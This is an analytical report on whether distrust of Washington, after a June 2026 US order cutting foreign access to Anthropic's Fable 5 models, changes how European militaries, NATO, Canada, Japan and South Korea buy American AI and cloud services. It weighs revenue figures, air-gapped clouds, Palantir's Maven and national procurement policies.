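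Britain asked Washington for an exemption and did not get one. It had some claim to one, since its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and few other allies had worked so closely with American AI companies. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting a model that "got switched off by a foreign government". The models had been out for three days, so those pilots can't have gone far.

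Canada published its national AI strategy, which promises to strengthen Canadian sovereignty, the week before the order, though some accounts of the reaction include it. After the controls ended, an executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where possible and "build around what we can't". The statement is partly promotional, since Cohere sells alternatives to American AI.

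Politicians had reasons to emphasize the shutdown. Two of the French critics were running for president, and the Commission already had a bill to promote. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, used the shutdown to argue that Europe should reserve its market mainly for European technology. Kerry counts 46 countries spending public money on about 135 national AI projects as of 2026, most of which must have started before June.

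The Commission's conduct after 30 June is better evidence of what it wanted to buy. It had just lost a chance to use Anthropic's Mythos, but on 1 July Regnier said it looked forward to more intensive talks with the company about getting access through Project Glasswing. In the meantime, Regnier said, it had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model from OpenAI, another American company. In late June the EU and several of its members had also signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for AI and critical minerals. This doesn't mean that European officials trusted Washington, because they had few alternatives for defending computer systems with the best available AI and were trying to get guarantees from the country that supplied it.

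### The harm to Europe was probably small

A week into the ban, Shamir judged that Europe was not, for now, significantly worse off without the two models. He expected Washington to restore access soon, partly because the order also stopped foreign researchers at Anthropic from working on the company's own models. Most European companies did not need the most capable model for daily work, and they could still use OpenAI's models or free ones that were a few months behind. American AI was also not yet as embedded in European public administration as American cloud services.

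Customers had little time to build anything on Fable 5, and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 could take over most tasks. In the inequality from the first section, the loss *L* was small because the switching cost *S* was small. A program that sends text to one model can often be switched to another with modest changes and some testing, while an office that leaves Microsoft has to convert its documents and retrain its staff.

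This makes AI models a more sensitive test of distrust than office software, because a worried customer can leave easily. A customer who left in June could also return just as easily in July. As AI agents take over longer tasks and companies build their procedures around one model, switching will become harder, and the next cut-off could do more damage.

Shamir thinks the harm would grow if a ban lasted and American models pulled far ahead. Clemens Fuest, head of Germany's ifo economic institute, was more worried. He put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5%, against 75% for the United States, which would leave Europe few places to run an alternative at scale. That shortage supports the case for building data centres in Europe, but it is less relevant to the June order, which would have applied to Anthropic's models there too.

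Since June, Anthropic has updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. This could make a future order more likely. In June the company could obey only by cutting off Americans too, which gave American businesses a reason to press for a quick end to the order. If Anthropic can sort users by nationality, Washington could cut off foreigners alone, and few American voters would notice.

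### What Anthropic's revenue shows

The restriction lasted 18 days, which leaves little to measure. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese newswire item on Anthropic's draft IPO prospectus, says that about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. But in September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude took place abroad (Malay Mail, 2025). The order therefore annoyed many more people than the revenue share suggests, though a lot of them were paying little or nothing.

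Anthropic took in $11,555m in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is an average of $127m a day, or about $42m a day from foreign customers if they account for a third of revenue. If all of them had stopped paying for 18 days, Anthropic would have lost about $760m. The real loss must have been much smaller, since its other models stayed on sale. To illustrate with invented shares, if Fable 5 would have earned a fifth of foreign revenue in those days and half of that went to older Claude models instead, the loss would be about $76m, or 0.7% of the quarter's revenue.

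On 1 June, before the order, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected $10.9bn for the quarter. The actual figure was 6% higher, even though the shutdown covered the last 18 days of June.

Any effect of distrust, as opposed to the shutdown itself, should appear from July on. The table combines Rijo's figures with the first-quarter revenue in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

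| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Fable 5 on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | no data | not yet released |
| Second | $11.6bn | 144% | 9 to 12 June |
| Third | $17.0bn | 47% | from 1 July |

Growth slowed sharply just after the order, but other explanations are much more likely than lost trust. No company of Anthropic's size can keep growing by 144% a quarter, which would make it 35 times as large after a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600m off third-quarter revenue. Revenue also kept climbing after the order, from an annual rate of nearly $47bn in mid-June, according to DW, to more than $65bn by mid-August.

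These figures rule out a collapse in foreign demand but not a modest loss. If a third of third-quarter revenue again came from abroad, a 5% fall in foreign sales would have cost about $280m, less than half the effect of the price cuts.

Because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, its American customers are a good comparison group. They lost Fable 5 for the same 18 days but had no reason to fear that a foreign government would take it away again. If spending by British, French and Canadian customers grew more slowly from July than spending by similar American customers, distrust would be a plausible cause. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, so a careful comparison would need their records too. Customers of Amazon's cloud can switch from Claude to another developer's model without signing a new contract.

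A draft of Anthropic's prospectus says that similar restrictions could happen again and that such actions could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Reuters saw the draft before Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) became public on 26 October. The draft also warns of possible "material revenue losses", but that phrase refers to February's ban on federal use and the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors cannot later sue them for hiding one, so the warning is weak evidence that any customer has left.

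Investors do not seem to have expected much damage. Jay Ritter, an American finance professor who studies share offerings, told DW during the ban that the market expected Washington to lift it soon. A prediction market still gave an 85% chance that Anthropic would announce an offering before November, almost unchanged from the week before.

### Mistral and Chinese models

The French company Mistral is the obvious beneficiary of distrust in American AI, because it is the best-known European developer of large AI models and already sells to governments. But it was growing fast before the order. Its annualised revenue had passed $400m by February 2026, about twenty times the level of a year earlier. So a large rise in revenue after June would not prove that the order helped unless growth sped up or new customers named the order as their reason for buying. It is unclear whether either has happened.

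Distrust could greatly help a European company as small as Mistral without noticeably affecting an American company's accounts. At its third-quarter rate of about $184m a day, Anthropic took in Mistral's February figure for yearly revenue in little more than two days. If 1% of Anthropic's revenue had moved to Mistral, Mistral would have more than doubled in size compared with February.

Chinese developers could gain for a different reason. Many publish their models' weights, so a company can run a model on its own machines, where no government can switch it off. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to Lutnick say Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Shamir says companies often prefer them to American models because they cost less. Those companies would probably have chosen them without the order, and many allied governments would hesitate to use a Chinese model for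 sensitive work even if it were free.

For most companies, the cheapest precaution is to keep a second model ready. Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, told Bracy that companies should include the sudden loss of an AI model in their continuity plans. A company that uses Claude can arrange to switch to an OpenAI model within hours, which would have been enough in June because the order applied only to Anthropic. A company worried that Washington might restrict all American frontier models at once would instead need a Mistral model or a downloaded one as its backup, which might cost very little until it was needed.

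## Defence ministries and NATO as customers of American AI and cloud services

NATO, Germany and Britain all signed new contracts with American AI and cloud companies in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. They did so even though, by the inequality in the first section, fear of a cut-off should change military purchases first, because armed forces have a much larger possible loss, *L*, than any company. An army that loses the software it uses to find targets and direct its units could lose a battle, while a company that loses one AI model can usually switch to another within hours. The clearest exception to this continued buying is the battlefield software of the American company Palantir, which several European armies have refused to buy.

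### What NATO, Germany and Britain bought

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar data and other reports into one picture of the battlefield, and helps officers plan and choose targets. According to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NATO's IT agency, NCIA, the alliance completed its purchase of the system on 25 March 2025, only six months after setting out its requirements. NATO did not disclose the price. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) notes that the allies were quarrelling over tariffs and Ukraine at the time.

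NATO's purchase of Maven is weaker evidence of trust than it looks. NATO must have drawn up the requirements around September 2024, before Trump won the election. The United States is also a member of NATO, and an American officer has always led Allied Command Operations, the command for which NATO's IT agency bought the system. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports in *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that two US Army officers run the team that introduced Maven.

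NATO has kept buying American software. On 7 July 2026, a week after Washington lifted its order on Anthropic's models, NATO signed contracts for a new air command platform with the American companies Palantir and Anduril and the French company Athea. According to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026), each company will install its product for testing, and NATO will then choose one for long-term use. That choice will be a better test of trust, because officials will be comparing American and French software for the same job.

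Google has sold its cloud to three military customers in Europe, all of which bought a version with no connection to the public internet. The German armed forces signed a contract in May 2025. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed one worth £400m in September, according to BeBeez's *UK's Ministry of Defence awards Google Cloud £400m contract* (2025). NATO signed one in November that Google Cloud (2025) described only as "multi-million-dollar".

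Britain has also gone furthest with Palantir. In September 2025 the company promised to invest up to £1.5bn in the country, and the ministry agreed to look for joint work worth up to £750m over five years. In December the ministry signed a three-year agreement without a competition. Chmura gives its value as £240.6m, about three times that of the agreement it replaced. That is about £80m a year, roughly four times the licence fees that American firms stand to lose from the five civilian switches described earlier. The promised investment gave British ministers a reason to sign whether or not they trusted Washington.

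### How an isolated cloud works

An ordinary cloud provider manages its servers over a network and can cut a customer off the same way. In an "air-gapped" cloud, the provider's software runs on servers with no link to the internet or to the provider.

The German military's version of Google's air-gapped cloud will consist of two physically separate systems in its own data centres, one for open data and one for protected data, according to heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* gives the end of 2027 as the target date. NATO's version, which includes Google's Gemini AI models, is for a centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, that studies the lessons of the war in Ukraine, Breaking Defense reports.

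The isolation protects against both surveillance and a sudden shutdown, because Google cannot reach the customer's files or send commands to the machines. But software updates still have to be brought in. For an isolated cloud that the German company Ionos is building for the federal civil service, staff carry them in on portable storage devices, according to a 2024 report on Nordot, a news platform. Attackers can also use such devices to get in. The Stuxnet virus, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection. A customer that installs an American company's updates has to trust their contents, wherever its servers are.

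| What the customer needs | Ordinary cloud after a cut-off | Isolated cloud after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Out of reach | Still available |
| Programs and AI models | Stop at once | Installed versions keep running but become outdated |
| Security fixes | Irrelevant, since the service has stopped | No new ones, though attackers have fewer ways in |
| Licences | End with the service | May run out, depending on the contract |
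| Servers and chips | The provider owns them | Work until they fail and spare parts run out |
| Skilled staff | Work for the provider | The customer's own, without the provider's help |

heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr* reports warnings from German politicians, among them the Christian Democrat Roderich Kiesewetter, that the Google deal leaves the country open to political blackmail. The threat would be weaker than with an ordinary cloud, because an isolated cloud would decline slowly after a cutoff instead of failing at once. But the German system will take about two and a half years to install, and a replacement might take as long. In a statement in the German parliament's lobby register, Google Cloud writes that it does not claim to have "the" sovereign offer and that the right degree of isolation depends on how sensitive the data is.

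### Whether Washington could switch off Maven

In October 2026 Ukraine reported that Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, had stopped working on fast-moving equipment such as the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attacks. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports conflicting explanations from American officials, Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries. In November Ukraine reported further disruptions along the entire front line.

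Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, Louis Mosley, then told Reuters that Maven was different. "There are no kill switches," he said, and neither Palantir nor the US government could turn the system off remotely. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven team, told AFCEA that the system runs on NATO's own servers in its own data centre and that NATO controls all updates. Both men want more allies to adopt Maven, but their account is plausible. SpaceX can restrict Starshield because it operates the satellites, which customers cannot host themselves.

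Mosley's assurance does not cover every risk. Washington could forbid Palantir to supply updates or support, and Maven would then decline as an isolated cloud would. Maven also displays information that comes largely from American satellites and aircraft. In March 2025, three weeks before NATO bought the system, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and the American satellite company Maxar suspended Ukrainian access to some images. If Washington did the same to European allies, Maven would still run but would show them much less.

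### When the company makes the decision

An allied force can also lose a service because the company objects to how the force uses it. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, many of them in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened a review, which it said relied on its own business records and did not examine the unit's files. It said the records supported parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of Microsoft's AI services and its storage in the Netherlands.

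On 25 September Brad Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. He said the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel, including those for cybersecurity. The American government, one of Israel's strongest supporters, had not asked Microsoft to disable the services.

The unit probably suffered little harm. According to The Guardian, it had moved the recordings out within days of the first article, several weeks before Microsoft acted. Stored recordings are fairly easy to move, but a unit that relied on Microsoft's AI tools for its daily work would have had more trouble.

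Microsoft's employees had protested for months against its work for the Israeli military, and such protests have worked before. Google was the original contractor for the Pentagon's Project Maven, from which Palantir's system grew. It withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). Seven years later Google was selling isolated clouds to NATO. A general choosing a supplier therefore has to consider the company's future policies as well as those of the White House. An isolated system helps in both cases because the supplier cannot switch it off.

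### Armies that turned Palantir down

The Swiss army examined Palantir's software and advised against using it. In December 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik described an internal assessment from a year earlier, in which army staff concluded that American authorities might gain access to the data and that the army would depend on Palantir's specialists. Palantir disputed that its software exposes customers' data. Isolated servers would remove much of the risk of American access, but the army would still need people who understand the software, possibly in the middle of a crisis.

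Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German military's cyber command, raised a similar point in April 2026. He ruled out buying Maven for now and called it "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database. Taken literally, his objection also applies to German companies. Mosley answered that customers can run Maven without Palantir, and that any employees involved would be security-cleared citizens of the customer's country.

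Daum's remaining candidates suggest that nationality matters too. In September he told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the military was evaluating 30 AI tools, most of them German. The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026) reports that he expects a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028. By November the military had a shortlist without Palantir, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report. A person familiar with the matter said the candidates would not match Palantir but should achieve about 80% of what is needed within a year. Germany is therefore accepting a delay and a weaker product to avoid Palantir, while installing a cloud from another American supplier.

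France is building its own AI-powered battlefield command system, Arcadia. The procurement agency told Reuters that it wants a version ready for the field by mid-2027. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) also describes Berthier, a language model that the French army has developed for staff officers. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all its services access to Mistral's models, on infrastructure under French control. France has favoured French defence suppliers for decades, so these projects are weak evidence of new distrust of the United States.

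The departure of an existing customer is more telling. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, had used Palantir since 2016 and renewed its contract in late 2025. In June 2026 it announced that it would move to the French company ChapsVision, according to *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, published by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank that promotes transatlantic cooperation. Germany's domestic intelligence service has also chosen ChapsVision. In November the police of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, decided to replace Palantir with a German supplier (Bech-Nielsen, 2026, *Tysk politi dropper kontroversiell Palantir- krigsprogramvare*). The police decision is less clearly about the United States, because German critics of police software have long worried about citizens' privacy, which would be at stake with any supplier.

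The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European alternative within two years. Its arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, told Reuters that Europe has the knowledge but that it is "very fragmented". A common project is still at an early stage. In the text the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) agreed on 17 July, the two governments promise only to "examine" a European "sovereign digital backbone" that might draw on Arcadia and German products, although *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a commitment to develop an alternative to Palantir.

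### Why most defence buyers have stayed

Allied armies have to fight together, so software is worth more to each of them if the others use it too. Maven has more than 10,000 users in NATO, and Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that all 32 member countries have access to it. Countries that refuse Maven at home therefore still work with it at NATO's headquarters, and France and Germany will have to connect their own systems to it. European companies can also supply software for Maven. *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), from NATO's military headquarters, SHAPE, lists Mistral among the AI developers whose models run on it, and David's team has added products from French, German, Finnish and British firms.

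The lack of equal substitutes matters most for complex software. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, told Reuters that he had "yet to find anything" that combines such varied data as flexibly as Maven. He is an American officer, but European officials also told Reuters that no European product matches Palantir's scale and experience in operations. Europe has suppliers for simpler needs, though. Ionos is building an isolated cloud for the German civil service, and the Austrian army could replace Microsoft Office with a free program. The newest AI models matter a great deal in cyber defence, and the EU had negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for its own agency just before the June order.

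Reliance on American weapons also makes replacing American software alone less useful. Many European air forces fly or have ordered the F-35 fighter, which needs American software updates and spare parts, and Britain's nuclear warheads are carried on American-made missiles. An American government that cut off an ally's battlefield software would probably stop these supplies too.

The *L* in the first section's inequality should therefore include only the loss that a different supplier would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cut-off would cost a country €10bn if its weapons and software were both American, and €9.5bn if only its weapons were. At a 5% risk of a cut-off, the expected loss is €500m, but replacing the software would reduce it by only €25m. If a country that builds its own aircraft and missiles could cut its loss from €3bn to €0.5bn by changing software, the change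 would be worth €125m at the same risk. This helps to explain why France, which has its own fighters and nuclear missiles, replaces American software more readily than Britain does.

Germany fits this explanation less well, because it has ordered F-35s but still refuses Maven. Switching costs probably explain the difference, since the German military had no Maven system to remove, while Britain's defence ministry had already built its data analysis on Palantir. In March 2026 Chmura expected defence ministries to keep American technology in isolated systems and not to leave their suppliers quickly. That has been true of clouds, but Germany, France and the Netherlands are now looking for European suppliers of battlefield software.

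## Canada, Japan and South Korea: allies outside Europe

Distrust of Washington does not determine how allied governments buy software. Canadians were far less likely than Japanese or South Koreans to call the United States a reliable partner in Pew's 2026 survey. Yet Canada's defence department has been signing larger contracts with American cloud companies, while South Korea kept them out of most of its public sector for years.

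### Canada: a trade war and bigger contracts

In early 2025 President Trump put tariffs on Canadian goods and talked repeatedly of making Canada the 51st state. Canada responded with tariffs. It had also passed a 3% tax on the Canadian revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Ottawa dropped it two days later. Washington had used trade to win a concession for technology companies, the reverse of what European governments worry about, which is that it will use technology to win concessions on trade.

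Prime Minister Mark Carney promised during the 2025 election campaign to cut government contracts with American technology giants, according to *National Defence Has Doubled New Contracts With U.S. Tech Giants* (Cosh, 2026). In November 2025 the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, took a more cautious position in *Digital Sovereignty* (2025). It concluded that storing data in Canada or hiring a Canadian supplier does not guarantee protection from foreign courts, although British Columbia's 2004 law had relied on local storage. It also listed export controls and sanctions among the events that could interrupt software, updates or support. The June 2026 order then cut off Canadian users of Anthropic's models.

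The Secretariat found no documented case of a foreign government seeking Canadian companies' data from their suppliers. That is only mildly reassuring, because suppliers may not disclose intelligence orders.

Shared Services Canada, the federal IT agency, has since opened a tender for a "Sovereign Canadian Cloud" that gives priority to Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled providers. Its statement to a parliamentary committee, *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates*, gives "increasing geopolitical risks" as a reason, which is unusually direct for an official document about an ally. But the agency's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, also argues that Canada's IT industry is too small to grow without help, which would be a reason to favor Canadian providers even if relations with Washington were excellent.

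The most concrete measure is a subsidy. Canada's C$1bn AI Compute Access Fund pays part of what Canadian companies spend on computing power for AI. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, describes new rules from November 2026 under which the rate depends on who owns the provider:

| Provider | Maximum subsidy from March 2025 | Maximum subsidy now | Company's own cost now, on a C$1m bill |
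|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned and controlled | 67% | 80% | C$200,000 |
| Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company | 67% | 50% | C$500,000 |

At these rates, an American subsidiary is cheaper for the customer only if it charges less than 40% of its Canadian rival's price. That is a far stronger incentive to buy Canadian than any plausible fear of a cut-off would create. But the subsidy applies only to companies in the fund, and the government will still pay up to half the bill of those that rent from an American firm's subsidiary. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants similar ownership criteria for federal contracts in general.

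Canada's federal departments still buy a great deal from American firms. They spent almost C$1.3bn on cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google between 2021 and 2025, including more than C$1bn with Microsoft, according to Global News' *Department of National Defence using U.S. cloud services*. The defence department accounted for only about C$13m, but it uses Amazon's cloud to coordinate and maintain aircraft and Microsoft's to support military pay.

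Cosh calculated that by early October 2026 the defence department had disclosed C$67.7m in new contracts with the three companies that year, compared with C$30.3m in all of 2025. The contracts cover consultants, licences and rented equipment as well as cloud services, so one large renewal could explain much of the rise. Canada's defence budget has also been growing fast. Cosh also cites a Toronto Star count of all federal purchases, which found that American companies have won C$7.8bn of contracts since 2025 and increased their share by 11 percentage points. That count is not limited to technology, but it is hard to reconcile with a general policy of buying less from the United States.

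Surveys give a different impression. In a KPMG survey reported by Kervin (2026), in *Support for Canadian AI is already part of public-sector policies*, 76% of public servants said their organisation's policy favours buying AI from Canadian firms whenever possible. "Whenever possible" leaves a lot of room, and so does "Canadian". The government described three companies that it hired to help develop a procurement chatbot as based in Ottawa, although all three have their headquarters abroad, as Collins (2026) reports in *Disguise Canadian?*

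Public money for Canadian companies can also reach American ones. Ottawa gave the Canadian AI company Cohere up to C$240m for computing power. Cohere is spending the money at an Ontario data centre built by the American firm CoreWeave, according to *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty* (Shannon, 2026), a critical blog post that cites internal government documents.

Canada's earlier rules may have made this dependence worse. Code for Canada, a non-profit that works on government technology, argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Playbook* that requiring departments to store sensitive data in Canada steered them towards the few large American companies with data centres there. It cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 85% of Canada's public cloud market.

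ITIF, the think tank that forecast the cloud industry's losses after Snowden, draws a different lesson from the same failure. Its *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026) argues that Canada should ask who can control a system in practice, not who owns it, and should treat security and industrial policy as separate problems. The distinction between control and ownership is useful, but ownership affects control when the owner's government can forbid the company to serve a customer.

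Microsoft is already selling to customers with these worries. In October 2026 it announced that Canadian customers would be able to run more of its cloud and AI services on their own infrastructure (McIntyre, 2026, *Microsoft beefs up its digital sovereignty tech as businesses seek more control*). A Microsoft manager told McIntyre that Canada, Europe and the Middle East were driving demand for such features.

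### Japan: a fifth supplier for the government cloud

Japan's Digital Agency opened in September 2021 to modernise the state's IT. A month later it chose Amazon and Google as the first providers for its Government Cloud, and Microsoft and Oracle joined in 2022. Ministries use the programme, and the government also wanted Japan's roughly 1,700 local authorities to move their main systems to it by March 2026, including those for resident registers and local taxes.

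No Japanese company qualified in the first two rounds, because each provider had to meet hundreds of technical requirements on its own. After complaints from politicians and the domestic industry, the agency let bidders fill gaps with other companies' products. In November 2023 the agency admitted Sakura Internet, an Osaka hosting company, on condition that it meet every requirement by March 2026.

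Distrust of the United States explains little of this. Joe Biden was president when the agency admitted Sakura, and most Japanese had called the United States reliable the year before. The government's most public scare about foreign access to data involved China, where engineers could see the personal data of people who used LINE, Japan's main messaging app. Several ministries suspended their use of LINE after newspapers revealed this in 2021. The Government Cloud contracts require providers to keep data in Japan and accept Japanese law, but neither condition would exempt an American company from an order under the CLOUD Act.

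Cost explains local authorities' complaints better than it explains the choice of Sakura. The government had promised to cut their running costs by 30%, but mid-sized cities surveyed in early 2025 expected those costs to more than double on average, partly because the American providers' fees rise in yen when the dollar strengthens. However, the agency had accepted Sakura as a provider more than a year before the survey, and a small provider with a new service is not obviously cheaper.

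Industrial policy best explains Japan's support for its own cloud companies. Its economic security law of 2022 allows subsidies for critical supplies, and the government counts cloud software among them. In April 2024 the economy ministry promised Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company, up to ¥50.1bn towards AI computing equipment built around chips from the American company Nvidia. Officials also worry about the digital deficit, the gap between what Japan pays abroad for digital services and what it earns from them, which passed ¥6tn in 2024.

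Economic security policy involves some fear of dependence, so the motives overlap. But admitting Sakura to the Government Cloud added a supplier without removing any. Amazon alone plans to invest ¥2.26tn in Japanese cloud infrastructure by 2027, about 45 times Sakura's subsidy. In October 2025 the Digital Agency agreed to use OpenAI's models in Gennai, its AI service for civil servants. Local authorities are also raising their own switching costs as they rebuild their systems on the Government Cloud, mostly on Amazon's part of it.

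### South Korea: a barrier older than the distrust

South Korea introduced its Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) in 2016 and in practice required public bodies to use certified cloud providers. To be certified, a provider had to run public-sector work on machines physically separate from those it used for other customers. It also had to keep the data and the staff who managed it in South Korea, and use encryption approved by the country's intelligence service.

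Hyperscalers make money by sharing the same machines and software among customers all over the world. To comply with South Korea's certification scheme, they would have had to build a separate cloud for that country's public sector, and for eight years none of the big American companies got certified. Unlike France's SecNumCloud, the Korean scheme did not limit foreign ownership, so an American company could in principle have qualified by spending enough.

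North Korean hackers were the main security concern, and South Korean agencies had long kept their internal networks physically separate from the internet. The rules also protected domestic providers such as Naver and KT from foreign competitors that were outselling them in the rest of the market. The country's competition authority found that Amazon had about 62% of the South Korean cloud market in 2021, against 7% for Naver. Private companies could choose any provider, and most chose Amazon. American firms therefore lost public-sector sales that they would probably have won without the certificate requirement, but not because Korean buyers distrusted them.

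The US Trade Representative complained about CSAP, South Korea's security certificate for cloud services, in its yearly reports on trade barriers. In January 2023 South Korea divided the certificate into three grades. For the lowest grade, which covers systems without personal data, it let providers use software instead of separate machines to keep public customers apart from other customers. Microsoft obtained this grade in December 2024, and Google and Amazon had it by the spring of 2025. Contracts for systems that hold citizens' records remained much harder to win.

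South Korea made Washington a broader promise in November 2025. As part of a deal that lowered American tariffs on Korean cars, it agreed that its rules on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. As with Canada's digital tax, the American government used its power over an ally's exports to help American technology firms. Such threats may reduce trust and still increase American sales, at least for a while, so a full account of how Washington's behaviour affects software exports has to include these gains.

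South Korea has also found that systems hosted in the country can fail. In September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon took more than 600 public services offline and destroyed a storage system that civil servants used for their work files.

South Korea's programme for home-grown AI models began the same summer. The science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, and offered them computing power, data and money. It wants their models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the best foreign ones, and it drops teams at regular reviews. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver and NC AI. Naver had built part of its model on a component from the Chinese company Alibaba, which officials judged incompatible with an independent model. Officials do accept American chips, however, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply South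 Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000 processors.

The government says it wants to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. That goal, like Japan's support for Sakura, would make sense even if the United States were perfectly dependable. Korean consumers also show no reluctance to buy American AI. OpenAI said in 2025 that South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States.

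### What Washington offers these buyers

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the program's terms (Federal Register, 2026), groups of companies must be led by an American company and offer packages that cover hardware and cloud, data systems, AI models, security and applications. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and Americans should own at least 51% of the company behind the model.

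Some allies want a role for their own industry. In exceptional cases, the department can let a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supply most of the hardware and cloud layer, the AI models or both, but only in a package for its home country. So Cohere could provide the models in a package for Canada but not in one for Japan.

The government promotes the approved packages abroad and may help sellers by speeding up their export licences and referring them for federal financing. Approval does not guarantee an export licence, and every sale remains subject to export controls. Foreign customers have no guarantee under the terms that the service will continue, so a package containing Fable 5 would have stopped working in June like any other. The department also prefers proposals for markets where American support could sway a choice between American technology and that of a "country of concern"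 such as China. The Japanese and Canadian governments are unlikely to buy a government cloud from China, so the programme does not address their actual choice between American suppliers and their own.

The Commerce Department received 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). A Commerce official said this was three times the number expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The applicants were sellers, so the number is not evidence of demand abroad. On 16 November the department named the first 33 groups and renamed the programme American SI Exports, for "Super Intelligence", as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Nineteen companies lead the 33 groups, and selection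 brings government support but not a contract, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

The programme had a list of suppliers by late November, but had hardly had time to produce signed sales. A simpler route, for groups formed around a single deal, opened only on 30 November. Even when sales come, it will be hard to tell what the programme added. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that it could become a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce, one of the companies chosen, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

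Pax Silica is a diplomatic agreement rather than a sales programme, and covers computing power, silicon, critical minerals and energy, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed its non-binding declaration with the United States in December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The 2026 AI Opportunity Statement commits its 35 signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Signatories give Washington some political support for its position on regulation but receive no guarantee of access to American models.

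### Did the June order spoil the offer?

Cameron Kerry, the former acting commerce secretary, argues that the Anthropic order undermined both initiatives. He says a government can hardly export a full set of AI technology while refusing the most advanced models to every foreigner. He adds that the order treated allies as adversaries and so encouraged them to treat the United States the same way. Foreign diplomats had already complained to him that Anthropic's Project Glasswing at first admitted only American participants. In February, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy, but that offer was hard to believe four months later.

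Carney drew a similar lesson more gently. He said that "nobody has done anything wrong" but that Canada would be at fault if it failed to "build out and diversify", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

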